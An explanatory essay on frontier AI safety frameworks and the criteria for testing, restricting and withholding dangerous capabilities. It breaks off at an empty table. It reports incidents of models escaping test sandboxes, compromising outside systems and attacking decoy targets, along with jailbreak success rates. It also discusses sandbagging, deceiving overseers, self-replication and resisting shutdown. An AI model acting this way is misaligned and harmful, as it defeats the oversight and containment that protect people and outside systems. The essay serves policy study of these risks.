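# Criteria for testing, restricting and withholding AI capabilities

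## The decisions: what to test, what to restrict, what to withhold

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, develop abilities during training that nobody specifically chose. A model that drafts business letters may also be able to explain a step in making a nerve agent or find a security hole in a web browser. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, therefore test new models for dangerous abilities, usually before release, and then decide who may use them and with what restrictions. Since 2023, about a dozen companies have published rules for these decisions, and a few governments have begun to write parts of these rules into law.

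A *capability* is something a model can do, or help a person do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes how competently the model does the task and under what conditions. The conditions matter because a model that cannot break into a computer from a chat window may be able to when given programming tools and a few hundred attempts.

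Suppose a developer has just trained a model that may be able to find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them. A criminal gang could use it to break into a hospital's computers. The programmers who maintain the software could use it to find and repair the flaws first. The developer does not yet know how good the model is at finding flaws, and the surest way to learn is to have it try to find some.

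This case closely resembles a real one. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. After more testing, OpenAI confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

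A developer in this position has four decisions to make, and public argument about AI safety often runs them together:

- which capabilities to test for at all
- whether to run a given test, and under what conditions
- what access to allow afterwards, and to whom
- whether to go on developing the model

A developer can reach different answers on what to test, restrict and withhold. It may think hacking ability is well worth testing for but refuse to run the most realistic test because that would involve attacking live systems. It may also withhold a model from the public while continuing to train the next version.

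### Choosing what to test for

A *capability evaluation*, or test, is a structured attempt to find out whether a model has a given capability and to what degree. Careful tests take time and money, so developers choose which capabilities to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three areas to track: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

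*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI safety research non-profit METR, compares twelve companies' policies. The dangers they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind also tracks harmful manipulation, while Cohere, which sells models to businesses, lists malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the usual grounds for listing a danger include severity, a credible path to harm, and added risk over existing tools.

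Leaving a capability off the test list is also a decision, though it rarely looks like one. If the developer of the flaw-finding model had tested only for help with biological weapons, it could have released the model without knowing about its ability to find flaws.

### Running the test

Tests range from realistic but impractical to cheap but indirect. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment starts with an ideal experiment that nobody could run, in which researchers would give determined people without expertise a model and basic equipment, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that has no model. A laboratory exercise with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen is more feasible. Most actual tests are simpler still, such as a set of biology questions. They are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely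 to manage it, but a high score doesn't show that a model could.

A tester can measure hacking ability by giving the model a known flaw and asking for working attack code. Astra scored 100% on one such benchmark, ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

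*Elicitation* is testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do. As Karnofsky explains, a model that seems to lack an ability may show it after different prompting, some extra training (*fine-tuning*) or the addition of tools. A tester who types one question to the flaw-finding model and gets a vague answer learns little, and would learn much more by giving it the program's source code, a way to run its own attacks, and a week to work. OpenAI measured Astra's exploit scores under the looser settings it offers to approved defenders, and its default product would have shown less ability.

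Strong elicitation also makes a test more dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems after someone accidentally left them connected to the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' normal cyber safeguards for the test, and that in one case an outside evaluator's test environment had the wrong settings.

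OpenAI later recreated the Hugging Face situation with decoy targets. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. I don't think a rate that high is a freak accident, and it is a strong reason to decide whether to approve or refuse each hazardous test.

For Astra, OpenAI required isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and automatic monitoring that could interrupt a risky run. It paused internal work that did not yet meet these conditions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

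### Allowing access

Much of what a developer can do after release depends on who holds the *model weights*, the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the flaw-finding model's weights can run it on their own machines and retrain it to drop its restrictions, neither of which is possible for someone who only sends it questions over the internet.

| Form of access | Who can use the flaw-finding model | What the developer can still do |
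|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Watch, change or stop any run |
| Trusted access | Vetted users, such as the maintainers of a browser | Monitor each user and withdraw access |
| Public hosted access | Anyone with an account, through the developer's servers | Monitor use, close accounts, update or withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Offer a new version, which users may ignore |

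Bengio and colleagues divide the range more finely, into seven steps. Some steps fall between the rows above, such as letting outsiders fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers. The last step is releasing the weights, training data and code without any restriction on use. These steps describe how much of the model a user gets. A developer can decide separately which users get it, as in trusted access, where a vetted defender might receive a more permissive version than the public does.

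*Safeguards* are measures that lower the risk from a model of a given capability. Examples include training the flaw-finding model to refuse a request to attack a bank, and using software that watches for such requests and blocks the account. None of them stops every misuse. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve attempts still got past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI adds further safeguards.

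A developer can also withhold a single capability and release the rest of the model. One method is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering can resist later harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Filtering suits some biological knowledge better than it suits the flaw-finding model, because repairing a flaw takes much the same understanding as attacking it. Refusals block access to an ability but leave it in the weights. A cruder method is to switch off a feature. Without a tool for running code, for example, the model could still describe a suspected flaw but could not try out an attack.

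OpenAI's plan for Astra combined several of these decisions. The company intended a general release with strict safeguards, limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend that access later to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Whether OpenAI "withheld" Astra depends on whether the word refers to the model or to its most dangerous skill.

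### Going on with development

A model can do harm even if the company never releases it. Thieves may copy the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. The model may also take unauthorised actions during training, as one did during a test in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's rules therefore require safeguards for a "Critical" model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

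After that incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, but continued smaller runs in the meantime. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. By 1 September, Axios was reporting that Anthropic had also paused some training.

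### How the rules arose

Most formal criteria for these decisions derive from the *if-then commitment*. If a model has capability X, the developer will delay release or further development until protections Y are in place. For the flaw-finding model, the commitment might be that if it can break into well-defended systems without help, only vetted users may have access to that ability, and thieves must have little chance of getting the weights.

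Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, thinks its main attraction is that people can sign the same commitment whether they expect dangerous capabilities next year or never. Those who doubt the capabilities will arrive can sign because they expect to do little more than the testing. The commitment also gives a company a list of protections to build before it needs them. The weak point is the delay, which is easy to promise in advance but harder to carry out when the company has a finished product and its competitors aren't delaying theirs.

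Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies joined later.

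By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies. Its comparison shows how much they vary:

| Element | Policies with it, of 12 | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
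| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. All twelve policies also provide for some form of oversight and for their own revision. Only six have conditions for halting both deployment and development, which is one more reason to treat the two decisions separately. METR's list of common elements includes no rule for when a test is itself too dangerous to run, a gap that would have been easy to miss before the summer of 2026.

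The number has probably not changed much since. The Frontier Model Forum refers to "more than a dozen" firms. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, graded nine leading developers. It credited five with new or updated frameworks, but all five were already on METR's list. It urged the other four, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, to publish full frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had both signed the Seoul commitments.

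Having a framework is a low bar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic's has gone from version 1.0 in 2023 to version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*. If-then commitments rely on a promise to pause, but according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. METR's figures for halting conditions predate some of these revisions, so they may overstate current commitments.

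The general approach has still spread. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, recommend testing before deployment and thresholds set in advance wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. In the United States, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of legislation up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while those that became law were more modest and close to what the industry already did.

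## Which capabilities are worth testing: severe, plausible, measurable and new harm

Developers mostly find the dangers they test for, so the rule for choosing what to test matters as much as the later thresholds. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The company tests new models for each tracked capability before deployment and prepares safeguards for when one crosses a threshold.

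OpenAI was still applying this framework when it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had said it would revise the framework to combine its safeguards for training and deployment.

For a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, four of the criteria work like this:

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | The flaw-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI (the most capable models) to severe harm | The model finds a flaw in software that many hospitals run, and a gang uses it to shut them down |
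| Measurable | OpenAI can build or borrow tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm | Testers give the model recently published flaws and count how many it can exploit |
| Severe | At least one plausible threat model in the area leads to harm above a fixed floor | The attack would have to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars |
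| Net new | Without frontier AI, existing tools could not produce the outcome at that scale, for that cost or in that attacker's hands | A government's hackers might have managed it in 2021, but a small gang could not |

A *threat model* describes in detail who might cause a harm and the steps they would take. The fifth criterion requires that people feel the harm immediately, or that no feasible measure can repair it.

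The "plausible" criterion requires a causal path to harm but sets no minimum probability, so a very unlikely route to disaster could qualify if someone could describe it. "Measurable" is the only one of the five criteria that describes the state of the tests rather than the danger. Two equally deadly capabilities can therefore get different treatment because researchers have worked out how to test for only one of them.

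A capability must meet all five criteria to get onto the tracked list, so wrongly judging that it fails one is enough to keep it off. Suppose a capability meets all five, and assessors have a 90% chance of recognising each one. If the five judgements are independent, the capability gets onto the list only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Requiring all five keeps the list short, which OpenAI wants so that it can give the worst risks the attention they need. It also makes OpenAI more likely to leave a capability off by mistake than to add one by mistake.

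### Where the criteria came from

OpenAI's framework credits Meta with part of the list. Meta (2025) had published a framework that February with four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's wording of the last two is nearly the same.

OpenAI made two main changes. It replaced "catastrophic", which Meta defines without numbers, with "severe", which has a numerical minimum, and it made measurability a separate criterion. Meta had included a similar requirement under "plausible", where it asks for at least one threat scenario that testers can simulate.

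The idea soon seemed to be an industry norm. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) also includes potentially instantaneous or irreversible effects among the features that justify special governance.

Meta published its second version in April 2026 under a new title, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It keeps all four criteria but adds that some catastrophic harms will fail them, for example because they unfold gradually or because people can partly repair them. Meta handles those harms through other safety processes. The framework also adds loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability.

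The new version also changes how much a model must contribute to a harm. In the 2025 version, a model reached the top risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model. The Center for AI Policy objected in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that "uniquely" was unclear if another model could do the same thing.

The objection is stronger than it may look. Suppose Meta and a competitor each have a model that could run the whole hospital attack. If either model were unavailable, the gang would use the other. On a literal reading, neither model is uniquely enabling, although either is enough to shut down the hospitals.

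Meta's lower risk levels might not have caught the problem either. They depended on *uplift*, the improvement a model gives people over what they could do otherwise. In Meta's uplift studies, the comparison group could use existing AI models. If the competitor's model was already available, Meta's model might have shown no uplift.

The 2026 version mostly replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", which two models can do at the same time. The older phrase remains in one part of the definition of the top risk level.

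### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI sets its minimum severity at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it deliberately set this minimum high and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

The law sets a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new legal requirements, including California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold far below the one in the Preparedness Framework.

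If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's floor is about 40 times the legal one for casualties and 200 times for money. Many serious disasters would fall between the two. Suppose the gang shuts down 300 hospitals for ten days, 400 patients die because treatment comes too late, and recovery costs $4 billion. That is eight times the legal floor for deaths and four times the floor for losses, but far below the Preparedness Framework's floor for severe harm.

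In practice the gap is narrower than these figures suggest, because OpenAI applies its floor to the worst plausible outcome in a whole area. Hacking is on the list because an attack on military or industrial systems could be catastrophic, and tests for that ability will often also identify a model that could shut down hospitals. The high floor matters most for capabilities whose worst plausible outcome is a few hundred deaths, because OpenAI wouldn't track those under the Preparedness Framework.

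The legal floor is harder to meet than OpenAI's in one respect, because the harm must come from a single incident. Meta lists large-scale fraud among its catastrophic outcomes, and fraud usually consists of many small crimes. If AI-run scams took $5,000 each from 40 million people, the total of $200 billion would meet OpenAI's severity floor. But a company could argue that the scams didn't meet the legal one, because no single incident came close to $1 billion.

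A harm may be unacceptable for reasons other than its size. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed criteria for "intolerable" AI risk that also include irreversibility and a short timescale. OpenAI's fifth criterion is similar but requires only one of the two, so a sudden harm qualifies even if people can repair it later.

### New compared with what?

*Added harm*, also called marginal risk, is the harm expected with a model minus the harm expected without it. Estimating it requires a baseline, meaning what people could do if the model didn't exist. OpenAI's definition of "net new" gives tools available as of 2021 as an example baseline. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so this baseline includes search engines, textbooks and ordinary software, but no modern chatbot.

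One of the framework's thresholds uses the same date. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 would. A *novice* here is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field.

A company could instead compare each new model with the best one that anybody can already download, since a criminal who can get the same help elsewhere gains nothing from the new release. The drawback is that this baseline rises each time a better downloadable model is released.

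Suppose 100 groups a year try to make a known pathogen, and with 2021 tools one of them succeeds. Five developers then release free, downloadable models one after another, each slightly more helpful than the last. All five follow the same rule against releasing any model that would add more than three successes a year.

| Best model available | Successes per year | Added over the previous release | Added over 2021 tools |
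|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | – |
| Model A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Model B | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Model C | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Model D | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Model E | 11 | 2 | 10 |

If each developer compares its model with the previous release, all five models comply with the rule, even though the number of successful groups rises from one to eleven. If they compare their models with 2021 tools instead, the rule already forbids model B.

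The fixed baseline also has a weakness. Suppose one developer withholds model B, but another later releases model C. Withholding model B then prevents at most two successes a year, and only until model C comes out, while people who wanted model B for vaccine research go without it. A developer that asks only what its own decision will change therefore has a fair reason to use the present as its baseline.

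When a company decides what to test for, it needs to know how much danger AI has brought in total, which a comparison with 2021 shows. If the baseline moved forward as models improved, a capability could drop off the test list once enough competitors had it, even though the danger would then be at its highest. A comparison with today's models is more useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, as long as someone also keeps track of the total danger.

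OpenAI uses both. It lists capabilities and sets its biological threshold by the 2021 standard. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, later judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The evidence about protection matters because a competitor's model that reliably refuses to help with weapons adds much less to the baseline than an equally able model with open weights.

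The baseline date can also change with little explanation. For AI's ability to speed up AI research, OpenAI measures the High level against what its researchers could do in 2024. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, asks why the baseline is so late, since in April 2025 OpenAI's models would already have been very close to the threshold if it were based on 2021. OpenAI gives no reason in the framework. A later date may be easier to measure against, but it leaves out the progress made between 2021 and 2024.

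Meta has moved towards a fixed baseline. Its 2025 definition of "net new" compared outcomes with what "existing tools and resources" could achieve, a phrase that could include existing AI. The 2026 version limits the comparison to tools without general-purpose AI. Meta made a similar change to its hacking scenarios. In 2025 it asked whether a model could carry out an attack for much less than the price of black-market services. That price would presumably fall as criminals began to use AI, so each new model would look less important. The 2026 version compares the cost with what would be feasible without frontier AI.

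### When a competitor goes first

The moving baseline returns in a clause of OpenAI's framework about competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that came with version 2, says the company would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. The framework then sets three conditions:

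- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The flaw-finding model illustrates the case for the clause. If a competitor has put an equally good model online with no restrictions, criminals will use that one. OpenAI's strict vetting would then mostly slow down the people trying to repair hospital software.

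One objection is that the clause invites a race to the bottom. OpenAI says the third condition is there to prevent one, and it does stop the company from becoming less protective than its competitor. But it still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards substantially. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of harmful requests and the competitor's stopped 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be the more protective of the two. If other careful companies adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for all of them.

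The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it depends on the baseline. Once the competitor's model is out, criminals already have much of what they want, so weaker safeguards at OpenAI would seem to add little risk. The next company could then use the same argument to weaken its own safeguards. As in the pathogen example, the change happens in small steps, but here safeguards get weaker instead of models getting stronger.

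Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of the three conditions, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it. The framework gives no number for a "meaningful" increase in risk and leaves that judgement to the company. A stricter clause could require an outside body to agree, or let OpenAI relax the safeguards only for vetted defenders, who lose the most from those safeguards. Even the current published clause is better than a company quietly lowering its standards under pressure.

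The clause applies only to safeguards. A competitor's release gives OpenAI no reason to stop testing for a capability, because the 2021 baseline does not change.

### Why persuasion left the list

The first version of OpenAI's framework included persuasion. According to thezvi, a model reached the Critical level if it could produce content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In version 2, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and did not move it to the list of subjects for further research. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own list the same year.

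OpenAI's stated reasons were that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-made content, and that persuasion risks do not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The company still bans using its products for political manipulation and investigates influence operations.

A definition of severe harm that counts only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses works badly for persuasion. If a model changed enough voters' minds to alter the result of a close election, many people would call that a very serious harm, even though nobody died and there was no obvious financial loss. Lowering the threshold for severity wouldn't help, because the definition doesn't count this kind of harm.

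thezvi suspects that the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion did the real work, as the only technical ground for the exclusion that the blogger could find. The post concedes that the criterion makes some sense, since people can deal with many harms after they start. But it argues that persuasion could be an exception, because the victims may no longer want to undo it. People who discover that a hospital's computers are down will try to repair them. People who have come to believe something false will often defend it, and a sufficiently persuasive model could also convince them that it isn't especially persuasive.

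This argument is much stronger for extreme persuasion than for ordinary persuasion. Most people who read a misleading political post will hear other views, and some will change their minds again. But a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests could persuade employees to hand over passwords or transfer money, which could plausibly lead to hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

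The exclusion of persuasion looks inconsistent. OpenAI tracks hacking and biology at levels that none of its models had reached in April 2025, because it wants safeguards ready in advance, but it seems to have judged persuasion mainly by the influence operations people were already running. At least the old Critical level of persuasion belonged on the research list by the standard OpenAI applies to hacking.

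Difficulty of measurement is a weak excuse here, since researchers can ask people for their views before and after they talk to a model. Legal requirements have since partly brought the subject back. OpenAI's Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation, but it calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no capability levels like those it has for hacking and biological weapons. The framework argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it. Monitoring can catch a network of fake accounts, but only once the campaign has begun, and it can't show in advance that a new model is far more persuasive than the last.

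### Dangers that nobody can measure yet

OpenAI puts some capabilities that fail its criteria into *research categories*. These are areas that could contribute to severe harm, but where the company thinks it needs better threat models or tests, or where the capability is dangerous mainly because it could defeat safeguards against something else. OpenAI promises to study them, improve the tests and share summaries of its findings where it can. The framework lists five, each with a possible response:

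| Research category | What the model could do | OpenAI's possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against a misaligned model, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked area |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in tests than in real use | Find a test method that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper limit |
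| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gain resources | Move it to the tracked list |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive overseers or sabotage the measures meant to control it | Require safeguards that hold up against this, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked area |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a nuclear or radiological threat | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

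Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a capability that fails only the measurability criterion. The harm would be severe, but much of the knowledge needed to build a weapon is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting. OpenAI also points to physical barriers to building one, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

Critics think a measurability criterion leaves out the dangers that people understand least. thezvi accepts the decision on nuclear weapons as reasonable prioritisation but strongly opposes the one on autonomy. thezvi argues that OpenAI defends only against moves someone can describe in detail, and that this is a poor plan against a system that may find moves of its own. The first version of OpenAI's framework treated "unknown unknowns" as a risk category. Under the second, OpenAI adds a danger once someone has identified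 it.

OpenAI said that its threat models for autonomous replication were not yet mature enough for tracking. thezvi replies that RepliBench, a new replication benchmark, came out the same week as the post, with results suggesting that models were already close to being able to replicate. RepliBench is only one benchmark, and a test of separate skills may not predict whether a model could survive on its own, but its release suggests that a judgment that a capability is not yet measurable can quickly become outdated.

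There is good reason to require measurability despite the critics' objections. Putting a capability on the tracked list creates duties, including safeguards before release and, at the Critical level, during development. A threshold that no test can detect would trigger none of these duties, so the company could promise to act on it and never have to. A vague category of unknown unknowns may be even worse, because it can look like protection without changing what anyone does.

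That is a strong argument against setting precise thresholds for capabilities nobody can measure, but a weaker one for leaving them off the tracked list, because OpenAI already has a way to act under uncertainty. According to the Governance Framework, the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. A lack of evidence therefore leads to more caution in areas OpenAI already tracks, but keeps a capability off the list when OpenAI decides which areas to track.

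If a model might be hiding its abilities during tests, OpenAI may assume a cautious upper limit on them, as the table above shows. This is better than waiting for a perfect test. OpenAI has also written provisional tiers for loss of control, a poorly understood danger. The three tiers in its Governance Framework range from a model that deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations to one that evades human control in ways monitoring cannot reliably detect. OpenAI calls most of this exploratory and expects it to change, but testers can at least begin to compare models against the tiers.

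Meta tests for loss of the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment or to monitor it in operation. It assumes that losing control of an AI system would eventually lead to serious harm, and it does not try to list every catastrophe that could follow, since many may be impossible to foresee. A model that can tell when it is being tested and change its behaviour accordingly counts as a warning sign, whatever it might go on to do. This approach covers only the controls that Meta has thought to check.

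## Disruption and speed as reasons to restrict

OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is based on deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. A model could also cause *disruption* by breaking or overloading a system that people depend on, such as a power grid, a court or the process programmers use to repair software. Disruption may cause little harm by any of OpenAI's three measures.

Disruption and harm often occur together, but either can occur alone. People can get through a disruption without lasting injury, and the AI-run scams in the earlier example would take $200 billion from their victims while every bank and telephone network worked normally.

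Suppose a fault or an attack stops a country's card payments for a day. Shops lose sales, drivers can't buy fuel, and a few people may fall seriously ill because they can't pay for medicine. Although almost everyone notices the disruption, very few people suffer lasting harm.

Disruption is harder to see when it comes from a large number of newly found software flaws. If the flaw-finding model sent a browser's maintainers 5,000 genuine flaws in one week, every computer would still work, but the maintainers could no longer expect to repair flaws before attackers used them. Any harm would come later and would depend on who learned of the flaws first. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its High level in cybersecurity. A model that removes the bottlenecks limiting attackers may upset the balance between attack and defence just by increasing the number of ordinary attacks.

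Rapid job losses are harder to classify. Losing a job hurts the person immediately, but it can happen without any system failing, and the employer may be producing more than before. Job losses become a disruption when so many people lose work at once that unemployment offices, retraining courses and mortgage lenders can't cope.

### The European definition of a serious incident

The European Union's AI Act makes disruption a legal category. Article 3(49) defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

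- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An infrastructure failure can therefore count as a serious incident even if nobody gets hurt. The definition triggers a duty to report, not a restriction. Under Article 73, providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have 15 days to tell the authorities about a serious incident, ten days if someone has died, and two days if infrastructure has been irreversibly disrupted.

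The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how it would interpret "serious" and "irreversible". "Serious" excludes very little, because the Act sets no threshold for it and the Commission's examples include any "disruption in social and economic activities". A day without card payments would easily qualify. Nearly all disruptions that don't meet both conditions therefore fail because they are reversible. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include the loss of specialised equipment that is not readily available, the disabling of a power substation that would take years to replace, and the corruption of financial records beyond reliable restoration.

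So "irreversible" covers some damage that engineers could eventually repair. A faulty AI system that caused the one-day payment outage would meet the definition if it also scrambled the record of who paid whom, but not if the cards worked again with correct balances.

Requiring irreversibility reserves the two-day deadline for lasting damage. But the Commission also wants reporting to give early warning, and a payment network that fails for a day and then recovers is a useful warning. The provider need not report that failure as a serious incident unless it meets one of the other three conditions. The OECD's scheme, which the Commission tries to follow, is better because it counts any disruption of critical infrastructure as an AI incident and keeps the higher category for disruption that is "serious and irreversible".

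Other EU rules partly fill the gap, because they require operators of important services to report severe disruptions. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the Commission proposes that sectors with equivalent reporting rules follow those rules and use the AI Act only to report breaches of fundamental rights. A regulator might then hear about an outage without learning that AI caused it.

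Oddly, the deadline can also be shorter for damaged infrastructure than for deaths. If a faulty AI system shut down hospitals and 400 patients died before the computers recovered, the provider would have ten days to report the deaths, but it would have only two days if the system wrecked a substation and hurt nobody. In practice, the provider may not know after two days whether the damage is permanent, and the Commission requires an initial report in that case.

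### The same change at different speeds

A system that copes with a change over ten years may break if the same change happens in one year. Suppose a widely used collection of software contains 12,000 undiscovered flaws, and its maintainers can repair up to 150 a month.

| | Flaws found over ten years | Flaws found over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Found each month | 100 | 1,000 |
| Repaired each month | 100 | 150 |
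| Still open when the search ends | 0 | 10,200 |
| Further time needed to repair them | None | 5 years 8 months |

Both searches end with the same repaired software, but in the faster one attackers have more than five extra years to learn about flaws that somebody has already found.

Assigning more people to repairs can shorten the queue of unfixed security flaws. When Anthropic delayed training its next model in late 2026, it moved staff to security work and found and fixed over 18,000 issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Unlike Anthropic, volunteers who maintain free software often can't pay for repairs or choose when to look for flaws.

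Whether a change is too fast therefore depends on how quickly other people can respond. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In the earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

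Speed matters more when one failure causes another. If card payments stop, filling stations may stop selling fuel, which would stop delivery lorries and leave hospitals short of supplies. If each of these steps took a month, people could intervene before the next. Each operator may have a plan for its own failure, but not for all its suppliers failing at the same time.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recognises both concerns. It says a risk's potential to be "systemic" can depend partly on whether it could develop faster than people can put countermeasures in place, and whether it could set off or worsen other risks. These are contributing features, so neither is enough on its own. That seems right, because a fast change that strains nothing important gives no reason to restrict a model.

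### Thresholds for the pace of AI research

Speed becomes the main criterion when the capability is AI research itself. Progress may accelerate as AI models take over more of the design, training and testing of their successors. Some economic models predict that many years of progress at the current rate could happen in months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025).

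Nobody can trace one route from this to a disaster, as they can for a hospital attack. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, consider it infeasible to model the harm pathways for something that has never happened before. They argue that faster progress would make every kind of misuse more dangerous, because defences built for one model may be out of date when the next arrives. New models might also be harder to understand and control. The three companies they compare all use the rate of progress as a threshold:

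| Company and date of policy | Rate that crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
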